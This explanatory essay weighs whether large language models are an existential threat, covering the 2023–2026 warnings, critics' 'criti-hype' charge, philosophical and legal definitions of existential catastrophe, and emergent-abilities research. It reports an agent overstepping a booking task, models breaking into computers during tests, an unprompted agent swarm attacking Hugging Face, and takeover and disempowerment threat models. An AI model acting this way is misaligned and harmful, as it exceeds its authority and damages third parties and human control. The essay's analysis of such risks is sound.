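# Are large language models an existential threat to humanity?

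## What the question asks and how it arose

Large language models (LLMs) are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, some of the people who build them have warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Critics, including computer scientists with no ties to the industry, reply that the warning is mistaken or that it serves the companies whose employees make it. Judging between them requires knowing what these systems are, how they have changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and what each side claims.

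### From text prediction to agents

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than on rules written by a programmer. In the first stage of building one, developers have the network predict the next word, or fragment of a word, at each point in vast quantities of text. Given "the capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability in future. After many repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and common patterns of argument, because these help it predict text.

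After this stage, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing a quiz. So developers train it again on examples of good replies to instructions and on people's judgements about which of two replies is better.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Developers supply a score instead of a text to imitate, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, whether or not they foresaw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, attributes a growing part of recent progress to this kind of later training and to letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate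 steps before they answer.

The last step is to connect the model to tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, which makes it an agent, an LLM that takes many steps towards a task without a human approving each one. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes this as a loop. An ordinary program sends the model the goal and the current situation and prompts it for the next action. The program then carries out the reply, records what happened and starts again. Millions of software developers use such agents every day, and Newport sees little to fear in them. He worries about agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions, and that run for days unsupervised.

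Much of the argument about existential threat depends on this change. In May 2023, Goudarzi (2023) could dismiss language models in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as systems that "predict text based on pattern analysis" and often get things wrong. At that time, a person typed, the model replied, and nothing further happened unless the person acted on the reply. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of that period could not act as agents "in any coherent way", and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

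The phrase "text predictor" describes the systems of 2022 better than the agents of 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that by February 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's own figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agent still works by producing text, but other software now executes that text as commands. Anyone who argues that a text predictor cannot be dangerous therefore has to show that prediction limits what the commands can achieve. The change does not prove that agents are dangerous either, since Bengio and colleagues also found that leading systems still had trouble counting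 the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

### Misalignment, and the routes to catastrophe

A model is misaligned when it pursues something that its makers and users did not intend and would not approve of. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for eight o'clock at a restaurant that is full. The agent finds a weakness in the booking system, cancels a stranger's reservation and takes the place. The user gets the table, but neither the user nor the agent's makers would have approved of the method. This differs from incompetence, such as booking the wrong evening, because the agent did something difficult and did it well. Journalists often say that such a system has "gone rogue". *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) explains that they mean it took action beyond the task it was given.

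The word "pursuing" is contentious. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that an LLM has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that people who speak of its goals are only describing regularities in its output. But in the restaurant example, the stranger loses the table whether or not the agent has internal goals.

A cancelled dinner is a nuisance. The fear is that far more capable systems, behaving in the same way, might gain control over things humans need and keep humans from taking it back. This is one route from language models to a catastrophe for humanity. A second is economic disruption, in which models take over so much paid work that most people lose their incomes and, in the worst versions, their influence over the governments and firms that shape their lives. This could happen even if every model did exactly what its owner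 asked. A third route is deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a pathogen. That is a separate question because it depends on who means harm and what safeguards exist to stop them.

### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The worry that AI could threaten humanity predates large language models. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, as Veiga recalls, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade. ChatGPT brought the subject to wide public attention. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months.

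Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It consists of one sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to group that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, among them Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely. The center wanted to make it widely known that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. The sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, attributed the danger to human existence to "future AIs" and listed misuse and misinformation among the immediate problems.

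In August 2024, the University of Bath (2024) announced that LLMs "pose no existential threat to humanity", based on experiments testing whether models acquire new skills without explicit instruction. Newspapers repeated the claim almost word for word, as in The Express Tribune's *New study states AI does not pose existential threat to humanity* (2024). The headlines were broader than the research. Iryna Gurevych, who led it, cautioned in the same announcement that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

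Warnings from inside the companies continued. At least four notable departures or mass statements between 2023 and the summer of 2026 were motivated by safety concerns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't*). In the latest, a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development. None of these reached as many people as what followed.

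On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social network X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people in practically every field. Coxon put the chance of human extinction within a decade at about 10%. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while a very similar post that Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million.

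His accusation was narrower than the coverage suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. The post carried unusual weight because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and still worked there, publicly agreed with it. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

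Four days after the post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

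Altman also called for a slowdown, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while President Trump played down the need for his administration to check the technology but conceded that some regulation was necessary. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the probability of disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed.

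### The charge that fear serves the companies

Some critics complained about the lack of evidence. Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post offered "no proof, and no specific examples" and so gave regulators nothing to act on. Others asked who gains from the alarm. This suspicion dates back at least to 2023, when the linguist Emily Bender responded to the extinction statement by accusing "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

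By 2026 the critics had a name for the practice, "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) describes how the practice might benefit AI companies. Frightened legislators may pass rules that rich companies can afford to follow and new competitors cannot. Talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. And a product powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to replace much of the workforce. That last point was hard to ignore because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

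Most of these critics do not accuse anyone of lying. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that alarm and advertising can coincide, and Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere too, but observes that every measure he proposed would benefit Anthropic and that he did not delay the share sale despite his concern.

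Some of the evidence doesn't fit the charge well. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still had a financial interest because he kept a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until 2027, and Altman gave safety as the reason, according to Choe's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Commercial motives in 2026 also don't explain why Turing and Wiener had the same fear when there was no product to sell.

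Even where the charge is correct, it affects only how far to trust a speaker, who may still be right. LaBossiere notes that people in the industry could be lying about the danger and still, by accident, be telling the truth. Neither their sincerity nor their commercial interest can replace evidence about the models. The popularity of a warning is also a poor guide to whether it is true. Lichtenberg cites work by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

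### Four questions that people run together

The two sides often answer different questions. Coxon wrote of systems that "will soon be" superhuman (quoted in Fortune, 2026), while the headlines of August 2024 were about ChatGPT and similar models of that time. Both could be right. According to Veiga's summary, the February 2026 safety report found early signs of some relevant abilities in the systems that existed then, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The finding does not settle whether later models could reach those levels.

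People also disagree about what the catastrophe would be. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's botnet would be a historic disaster, but humanity would survive it. LaBossiere doubts that AI could kill everyone even if things went very badly.

The answer also depends on how directly AI would have to cause the catastrophe. A system that disabled power and food supplies and resisted every attempt to stop it would kill people directly. Mass unemployment caused by AI might instead weaken governments and embitter rival states until they fought a deadly war. AI would then have contributed to a catastrophe that people brought about, and whether to call it an existential threat depends on how much weight one gives to that contribution.

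"AI could kill everyone" may mean that extinction is possible or that it is likely enough to act on. Hubinger makes a claim about likelihood when he puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Hinton has given a figure of 10% to 20% but calls all such numbers gut feeling. The 2023 statement made no claim about likelihood, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed it as readily as someone who put it at one in five.

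## What counts as an existential threat

Philosophers who study the end of humanity, scholars of international security and legislators define the worst disasters differently. For example, a world in which people live comfortably but have no say in their future is an existential catastrophe by some definitions but not by others.

An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that such an event happens. An existential threat is whatever carries that risk, if the risk is large enough to matter. Even specialists mix these terms up. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a paper that estimated the chance of a pandemic "causing an existential risk" at one in ten thousand. The estimate was presumably for the chance of a pandemic causing extinction, since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of that.

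### Extinction alone

On the simplest definition, only human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, word it as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". This definition is easy to understand, and applying it doesn't require deciding what makes a future good. They recommend the plainer phrase "extinction risk" for this meaning.

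Defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction needs two qualifications. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of rival definitions, Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out whatever happens, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. So the extinction has to be premature. The definition also can't depend on the boundaries of a biological species. If our descendants slowly evolve into something wiser and healthier than we are, *Homo sapiens* will have disappeared without anyone suffering a disaster. Greaves therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

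Under that wording, AI could kill every human being without causing an existential catastrophe. If the machines that killed us had minds and feelings of their own and then flourished for a million years, intelligent, sentient life from Earth would have survived. Greaves accepts that replacement by such beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Most people who worry about extinction would disagree, and Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, treats a similar case, called "bad extinction", as a counterexample. The question hardly arises with asteroids, because they would not replace humans with other intelligent beings.

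Another objection is that the extinction definition leaves out disasters that people survive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian government that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins agriculture and kills everyone. Under that definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. But most of what was valuable was lost when the regime took power, and after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

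### Lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this debate with a broader meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car and a fatal crash are both personal risks, but the victim can endure only the first. An existential risk affects all of humanity, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

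He excluded disasters he considered endurable from this category, including global recessions ("even major ones"), a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. He called such events extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them. He excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan for the same reason, although it might wipe out the cities it hit.

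In 2013 Bostrom revised the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This became the most cited definition in the field. It works well for the surveillance state because it places the catastrophe at the moment the regime takes over.

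The words "potential" and "desirable" cause difficulty because, as Torres observes, no fact could settle a dispute about them. Someone who hopes technology will greatly extend human abilities may think a permanent return to hunting and gathering would ruin human potential, while an anarcho-primitivist, who thinks civilisation was a mistake, may think it would fulfil that potential. Torres also finds "permanent" too strict, because it would exclude a collapse of civilisation that lasted a billion years before recovery.

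In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's version. In her reading, Ord leaves out extinction only because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something broader than the species. According to Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, it is enough that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", even if there is still a remote chance of recovery.

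Under this definition, a catastrophe need not cause immediate harm. If people permanently gave up further technological progress, nobody would die of the decision, but Ord would count it as existential if humanity could have achieved far more. He compares it to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once but has already lost much of what it could have become. Readers who care mainly about keeping what humanity has now may find this view too demanding, since doing only that could count as a catastrophe.

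Ord deliberately did not define "potential" precisely. Greaves shows that one natural reading, the best future still open to humanity, fails in the case of a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of falling. The best future would still be possible, so on this reading humanity would have lost no potential, although almost everyone would say that something terrible had happened.

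### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already addressed cases of this kind in 2015 by defining an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". To find the expected value of the future, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. If a free future is worth 100 points, a future under the dictatorship is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 1%, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. The dictatorship has lowered the expected value from 100 to 1, even though the best possible future is as good as before.

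This also sensibly implies that if the last hope of escape later disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses the one point that remained. If people do escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

Greaves turns the definition into a formula. Let E be the expected value of the future before an event, and let E(C) be its expected value if the event C happens. Let E(X) be its expected value if humanity instead went extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

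E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is the fraction that counts as "large". The left side is what the event costs, and the bracket on the right is what immediate extinction would cost. Extinction therefore serves as the measure for everything else. Greaves suggests 90% for α but adds that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't regard this looseness as a defect of the formula, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is just as vague.

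The measure works only if extinction is itself very bad, which some philosophers deny. On certain views in population ethics, someone who is never born loses nothing. Other philosophers prioritize preventing suffering over happiness so strongly that an empty world might not be worse than ours. Greaves notes that even these people could regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, but they would need a different measure.

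Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording of the definition also covers temporary disasters. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could match that of extinction. She would rather reserve the term for lasting damage, so her preferred definition requires a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value.

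### Before or after the event, and by whose probabilities

An existential catastrophe could be defined without probabilities, by the loss an event actually causes. Greaves finds this option defensible, but it has awkward results. When an AI-backed dictatorship takes over, nobody can be certain that it will last, so nobody could yet say for sure that an existential catastrophe has occurred. Helping a stranger across the road may also slightly change who meets whom and which children are later born. If one of those children founded a world dictatorship, the help would count as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

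Judging in advance avoids this, since nobody helping a stranger has reason to expect tyranny. But it requires probabilities, and the sources disagree about which ones to use. Bostrom uses the best subjective estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people who ran it could not rule the disaster out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, by which the test presumably never posed an existential risk. Greaves prefers the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, whatever that person believes.

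Warnings about AI mix different kinds of probability. Hinton's gut feeling of 10% to 20% is a personal degree of belief. A critic who replies that no evidence supports the figure is talking about evidential probability. The critic may be right, but weak evidence for a high probability does not show that the danger is small.

Greaves also distinguishes a catastrophe from the discovery of one. Suppose people living under a world dictatorship reasonably hope to overthrow it, then discover that its AI technology had already made it unbeatable. The discovery changes only what they know, yet it might look like the catastrophe, because updating on it greatly lowers the expected value of the future. Greaves therefore asks what an event would *bring about*, holding fixed whatever was already true. By this test, the catastrophe was the takeover, even if nobody realized at the time that it was irreversible.

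### Three endpoints

A definition of existential threat based on value is hard to apply to language models because researchers can't measure the expected value of the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead uses three outcomes that an investigator could in principle recognise.

*Human extinction* means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A disaster that killed billions of people would not be extinction if anyone survived. Even if too few people were left for the population to reproduce, humans would not yet be extinct, although they might become so.

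*Unrecoverable collapse* means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a civilisation. Recovery would require enough organisation, knowledge and industry for a worthwhile future, but the new civilisation would not have to resemble ours. A collapse that lasts for centuries does not count if recovery remains possible.

*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans have lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, though they might still be numerous, healthy and rich. This can happen without any disaster, as institutions hand over one decision after another to machines. Ordinary delegation does not count if it can be reversed, as when a pilot can switch off the autopilot. To keep their influence, people need working institutions through which they can challenge a machine's decisions and change its aims, but they do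 not need to supervise its every action.

The outcomes are not a sequence of worsening stages. Extinction could happen without a collapse beforehand, and disempowerment could accompany either prosperity or ruin. The number of deaths is therefore a poor way to distinguish a bad disaster from an existential one. Survivors might recover fully from a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, while a loss of control that killed no one might be permanent.

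Evidence of severe harm is therefore not yet evidence for any of these outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a typical path to catastrophe into steps: something dangerous begins, it has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument. If an AI system shut down a continent's power grids, that would demonstrate the early steps. We would learn much less about whether engineers elsewhere could restart the grids, and almost nothing about whether people who live with little electricity would die.

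They also express the point in terms of probability. Let p be the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and let Q be the chance that humanity then avoids all three endpoints. The chance that such a catastrophe leads to an existential outcome is then p × (1 − Q). With invented numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding the endpoints give 0.5%. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is may still differ a hundredfold in their final estimates because they disagree about human resilience. The total must also include existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, chiefly gradual disempowerment, which kills nobody. Someone who put those outcomes at 2% would reach a total of 2.5%.

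Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a collapse is not irreversible just because the estimated chance of recovery is low or because recovery has not happened by some date. One would have to explain why survivors could never rebuild. People who claim that AI will ruin the world economy for good must meet the same standard.

### The older meaning in security studies

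Scholars of international relations were using "existential threat" in another sense before Bostrom's paper appeared. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security* (1998), the central text of what their colleagues call the Copenhagen School. For them, a threat is existential relative to a particular thing whose survival is at stake, which they call the referent object. In the examples in LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory*, the referent object is the state in military affairs, but it may be a group's identity in social life or an endangered species in environmental politics. Asking whether something is an existential threat is therefore incomplete without naming the object. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* frames this as a series of short questions, beginning "Security for whom? Security from what?"

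Survival here means more than continuing to exist. According to Floyd (2019), in *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?*, the three authors used "existential threat" to mean a threat to the "essential quality of existence". A state that keeps its territory and people can still face an existential threat if it loses what makes it a functioning state.

The theory is also more about how people talk about dangers than about the dangers themselves. "Securitisation" means presenting an issue as an urgent threat to survival in order to take it out of ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the claim justifies measures the normal rules would not allow. In the original theory, securitisation succeeds when an audience accepts the claim and someone breaks the rules because of it. Much of the 2026 argument about AI fits this description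 at least partly. Coxon said humanity was in danger and insisted on urgency, but Amodei, in an outline for legislation, asked for new rules made in the usual way.

The theory can make listeners more alert to what speakers hope to achieve with the phrase. Like the accusation that speakers have a commercial motive, it can't show that the danger is unreal.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde were strict about what counts as an existential threat in the economy. Firms and workers in a market economy are supposed to be insecure, because competition depends on the possibility of failure. A company therefore has no claim to survive merely because bankruptcy would end it. By Floyd's account, Buzan and his colleagues treat the collapse of a firm or bank as existential only if it threatens the whole economic system, and an economic threat to a state as existential only if the state may lose access to supplies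 from outside. They discuss trade deficits, foreign competition and debt as dangers, but these do not qualify by themselves.

They also suspected that much of what people call economic security is really about another kind of survival. A government that runs out of money may be unable to pay its army, which makes the threat military. Mass poverty may set off an uprising that threatens the regime. If AI took most jobs, the existential threat in this older sense might be to a democracy or a welfare state, even if nobody doubted that humanity would survive.

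Floyd thinks the restrictions contradict the rest of the theory. If a threat becomes a security matter because speakers and audiences treat it as one, scholars shouldn't decide which threats are legitimate. Her example is Russia's pressure on Ukraine in 2013. Russia tightened customs checks and threatened to call in gas debts to stop Ukraine signing an association agreement with the European Union. An adviser to President Putin called signing a "suicidal step". Floyd argues that Russia was protecting the customs union it led, which included Belarus and Kazakhstan. Officials used the language of survival for a trade arrangement, and sanctions followed. She concludes that securitisation doesn't require an existential threat, which is a useful caution against reading too much into the word "existential".

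### Legal thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and regulates developers of the most powerful AI models, sets a much lower bar for what it calls a "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

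Fifty people are about one in 160 million of the world's population, and $1 billion is less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Amodei's botnet might exceed the financial threshold hundreds of times over, yet humanity would survive it. The "global catastrophic risk" of Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković falls between the legal and philosophical definitions. Convergence Analysis quotes their description of it as a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A severe pandemic or a worldwide famine would fall into this category.

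The low legal bar makes sense because the law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which would be of little use if the duty began only when civilisation was about to end. But a company that reports a "catastrophic risk" under the law is not necessarily reporting a danger to humanity. Conversely, the law might not cover an existential threat such as a slow loss of human influence, because it requires a single incident.

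### Three cases with numbers

Invented cases show how much the definitions differ. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 points today, and immediate, painless extinction is worth 0. An event is then an existential catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense when it lowers that expected value by more than 50 points if α is 50%, or by more than 90 points if α is 90%.

In the first case, AI puts most people out of work, and the world spends thirty years in a depression before it fully recovers. Suppose humanity would otherwise have 3,000 equally good years ahead. Even if the thirty years of depression were completely worthless, the loss would be only 1 point. With only a century ahead, the loss would be 30 points, which is still below both thresholds. This calculation assumes that recovery is certain and leaves aside whether a depression might set off something worse.

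In the second case, civilisation collapses and has a 50% chance of recovering. A recovered civilisation would be worth 90 points, because of the time lost, and permanent bare subsistence would be worth 4. The expected value after the collapse is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 4 = 47, so the collapse reduces the expected value by 53 points.

In the third case everyone is healthy and rich, but AI systems make every important decision and humans can never regain control. No calculation can determine how much this future is worth. Someone who cares mostly about comfort might give it 80 points, while someone who thinks that people must govern themselves for their lives to go well might give it 5.

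| Definition | Thirty-year depression, then recovery | Collapse with a 50% chance of recovery | Prosperous humans with no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | No | Only if recovery fails | Yes, if influence was most of what made the future desirable |
| Ord, 2020 | No | Not while recovery is more than a remote chance | Yes, on the same condition |
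| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, α = 50% | No: costs 1 | Yes: costs 53 | No if worth 80, yes if worth 5 |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, α = 90% | No: costs 1 | No: costs 53 | No if worth 80, yes if worth 5 |
| Actual loss, judged afterwards (an option in Greaves) | No | No if it recovers (costs 10), yes if not (costs 96) | No if worth 80, yes if worth 5 |
| Endpoints of Sienicki and Sienicki | No | Only if recovery has become impossible | Yes, if the loss curtails humanity's future enough |
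| Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde | Not for humanity; possibly for a state that loses outside supplies | Yes, for states and the world economy | Yes, for human self-government |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | Yes, if one listed incident caused it | No |

The depression does not come close to meeting any definition of an existential threat to humanity. Calling AI-driven unemployment such a threat requires arguing that it would never end or that it would lead to something else that does meet a definition.

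Small changes in the numbers can change whether the collapse counts as an existential catastrophe. If subsistence were worth 12 points instead of 4, the expected value after the collapse would be 51 and the loss 49, so the collapse would not count even with α at 50%. With subsistence at 4, if the survivors later lose their last chance of recovery, the expected value drops from 47 to 4, a loss of about 91% of what was left. With α at 90%, this later loss is the existential catastrophe and the collapse is not, even if the collapse killed billions of people and the later loss killed nobody. If the survivors instead rebuild, the value rises from 47 to 90, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord could call the recovery a eucatastrophe.

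Disagreement over the third case is about values. Two people could accept the same forecast in every detail and still disagree about whether it described an existential catastrophe, so more evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement.

### What a speaker has to specify

Anyone who calls AI an existential threat needs to say whose existence is at stake. It could be that of the human species, intelligent life in general, a civilisation, a state or an economic system. Torres suggests that the relevant group is the present population or any future population we care about. It would then not be an existential catastrophe if our species evolved into a better one, but it would be if intelligent machines killed and replaced us. People who care about different successors will still reach different answers.

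Claims about existential threats need to state separately how much would be lost and how likely we would be to regain it. "Billions would die" describes only the size of the loss, and "We would lose control" leaves open how much control we would lose and for how long. Coxon's warning was fairly precise because extinction is total and final. The University of Bath's denial of any existential threat was much less precise because the university did not say whether permanent disempowerment would have counted.

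Finally, an estimate of likelihood needs a probability, a period, such as Coxon's decade, and a set of circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki add that any estimate depends on how people deploy the systems and on what evidence the estimator has. None of the philosophers' definitions specifies how probable a catastrophe must be to count as a threat. Greaves's α measures how much an event would destroy if it happened, so an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-billion chance can be just as existential as one with a one-in-ten chance.

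## The view that language models cannot be one, because of how they work

Some researchers think language models cannot cause a catastrophe because of how they work, so they see no point in estimating its probability. They argue that a system that continues text has no plans of its own and no grasp of the physical world, and that making it larger will not give it either. If they are right, the warnings of 2026 were mistaken. The main experimental support for this view comes from a study of "emergent abilities", which are skills that appear in large models but not in smaller ones.

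### Emergent abilities and in-context learning

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Larger models have the ability and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities. If arithmetic could appear without warning, so might deception or long-range planning, and a laboratory might discover a dangerous ability only after it had built a model that has it.

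Researchers disagree about how sudden the jumps are. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, replaced right-or-wrong marking with partial credit and found that the curves became smooth. Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit measures arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random starting values. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. That would make the jump predictable on average across many runs, but not for a company that trains a single enormous model.

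In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Suppose a user types "cheese: yes, hammer: no, bread: yes, window:" and the model continues with "no". The model has inferred from the three examples, without being told, that the question is whether people can eat the thing. Its parameters have not changed. Only sufficiently large models can do this, so some of the abilities that seem to appear with size may really be in-context learning.

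### What the experiments found

Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva, Rachneet Sachdeva, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and Iryna Gurevych tested that suspicion in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, presented at a leading computational linguistics conference in August 2024. The University of Bath based its announcement that LLMs pose no existential threat on this research.

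They thought earlier researchers had failed to separate skill at a task from skill at continuing a pattern, because many tests of large models put worked examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning, the later training on good replies to instructions, creates the same problem, because a tuned model might rely on its skill at continuing patterns even without examples. The team therefore ran tasks with and without examples, on models with and without instruction tuning, since only an untuned model given no examples could show an ability that came from size alone.

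The tests covered 22 tasks and four families of models: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. An early version of the paper describes more than 1,000 experiments and 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. The team counted correct answers even when they were worded unexpectedly.

Without examples or tuning, the models did barely better than guessing. Earlier work had classed 14 of the tasks as emergent, but only two still looked emergent under these conditions. Both fit the team's theory, because *Hindu Knowledge* is a quiz that a model can answer from memory and *Nonsense Word Grammar* tests a sense of grammar. The team concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic skill together explain the many abilities that had seemed new.

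In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) asked what instruction tuning adds. They tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families and compared them with untuned originals that were given examples in their prompts. Tuned and untuned models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. The researchers infer that the text a model first learned from limits what it can do, and that the tuning data also has some influence. They cite tests in which tuned models struggled to add in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written as 10, although the logic is the same as in base 10.

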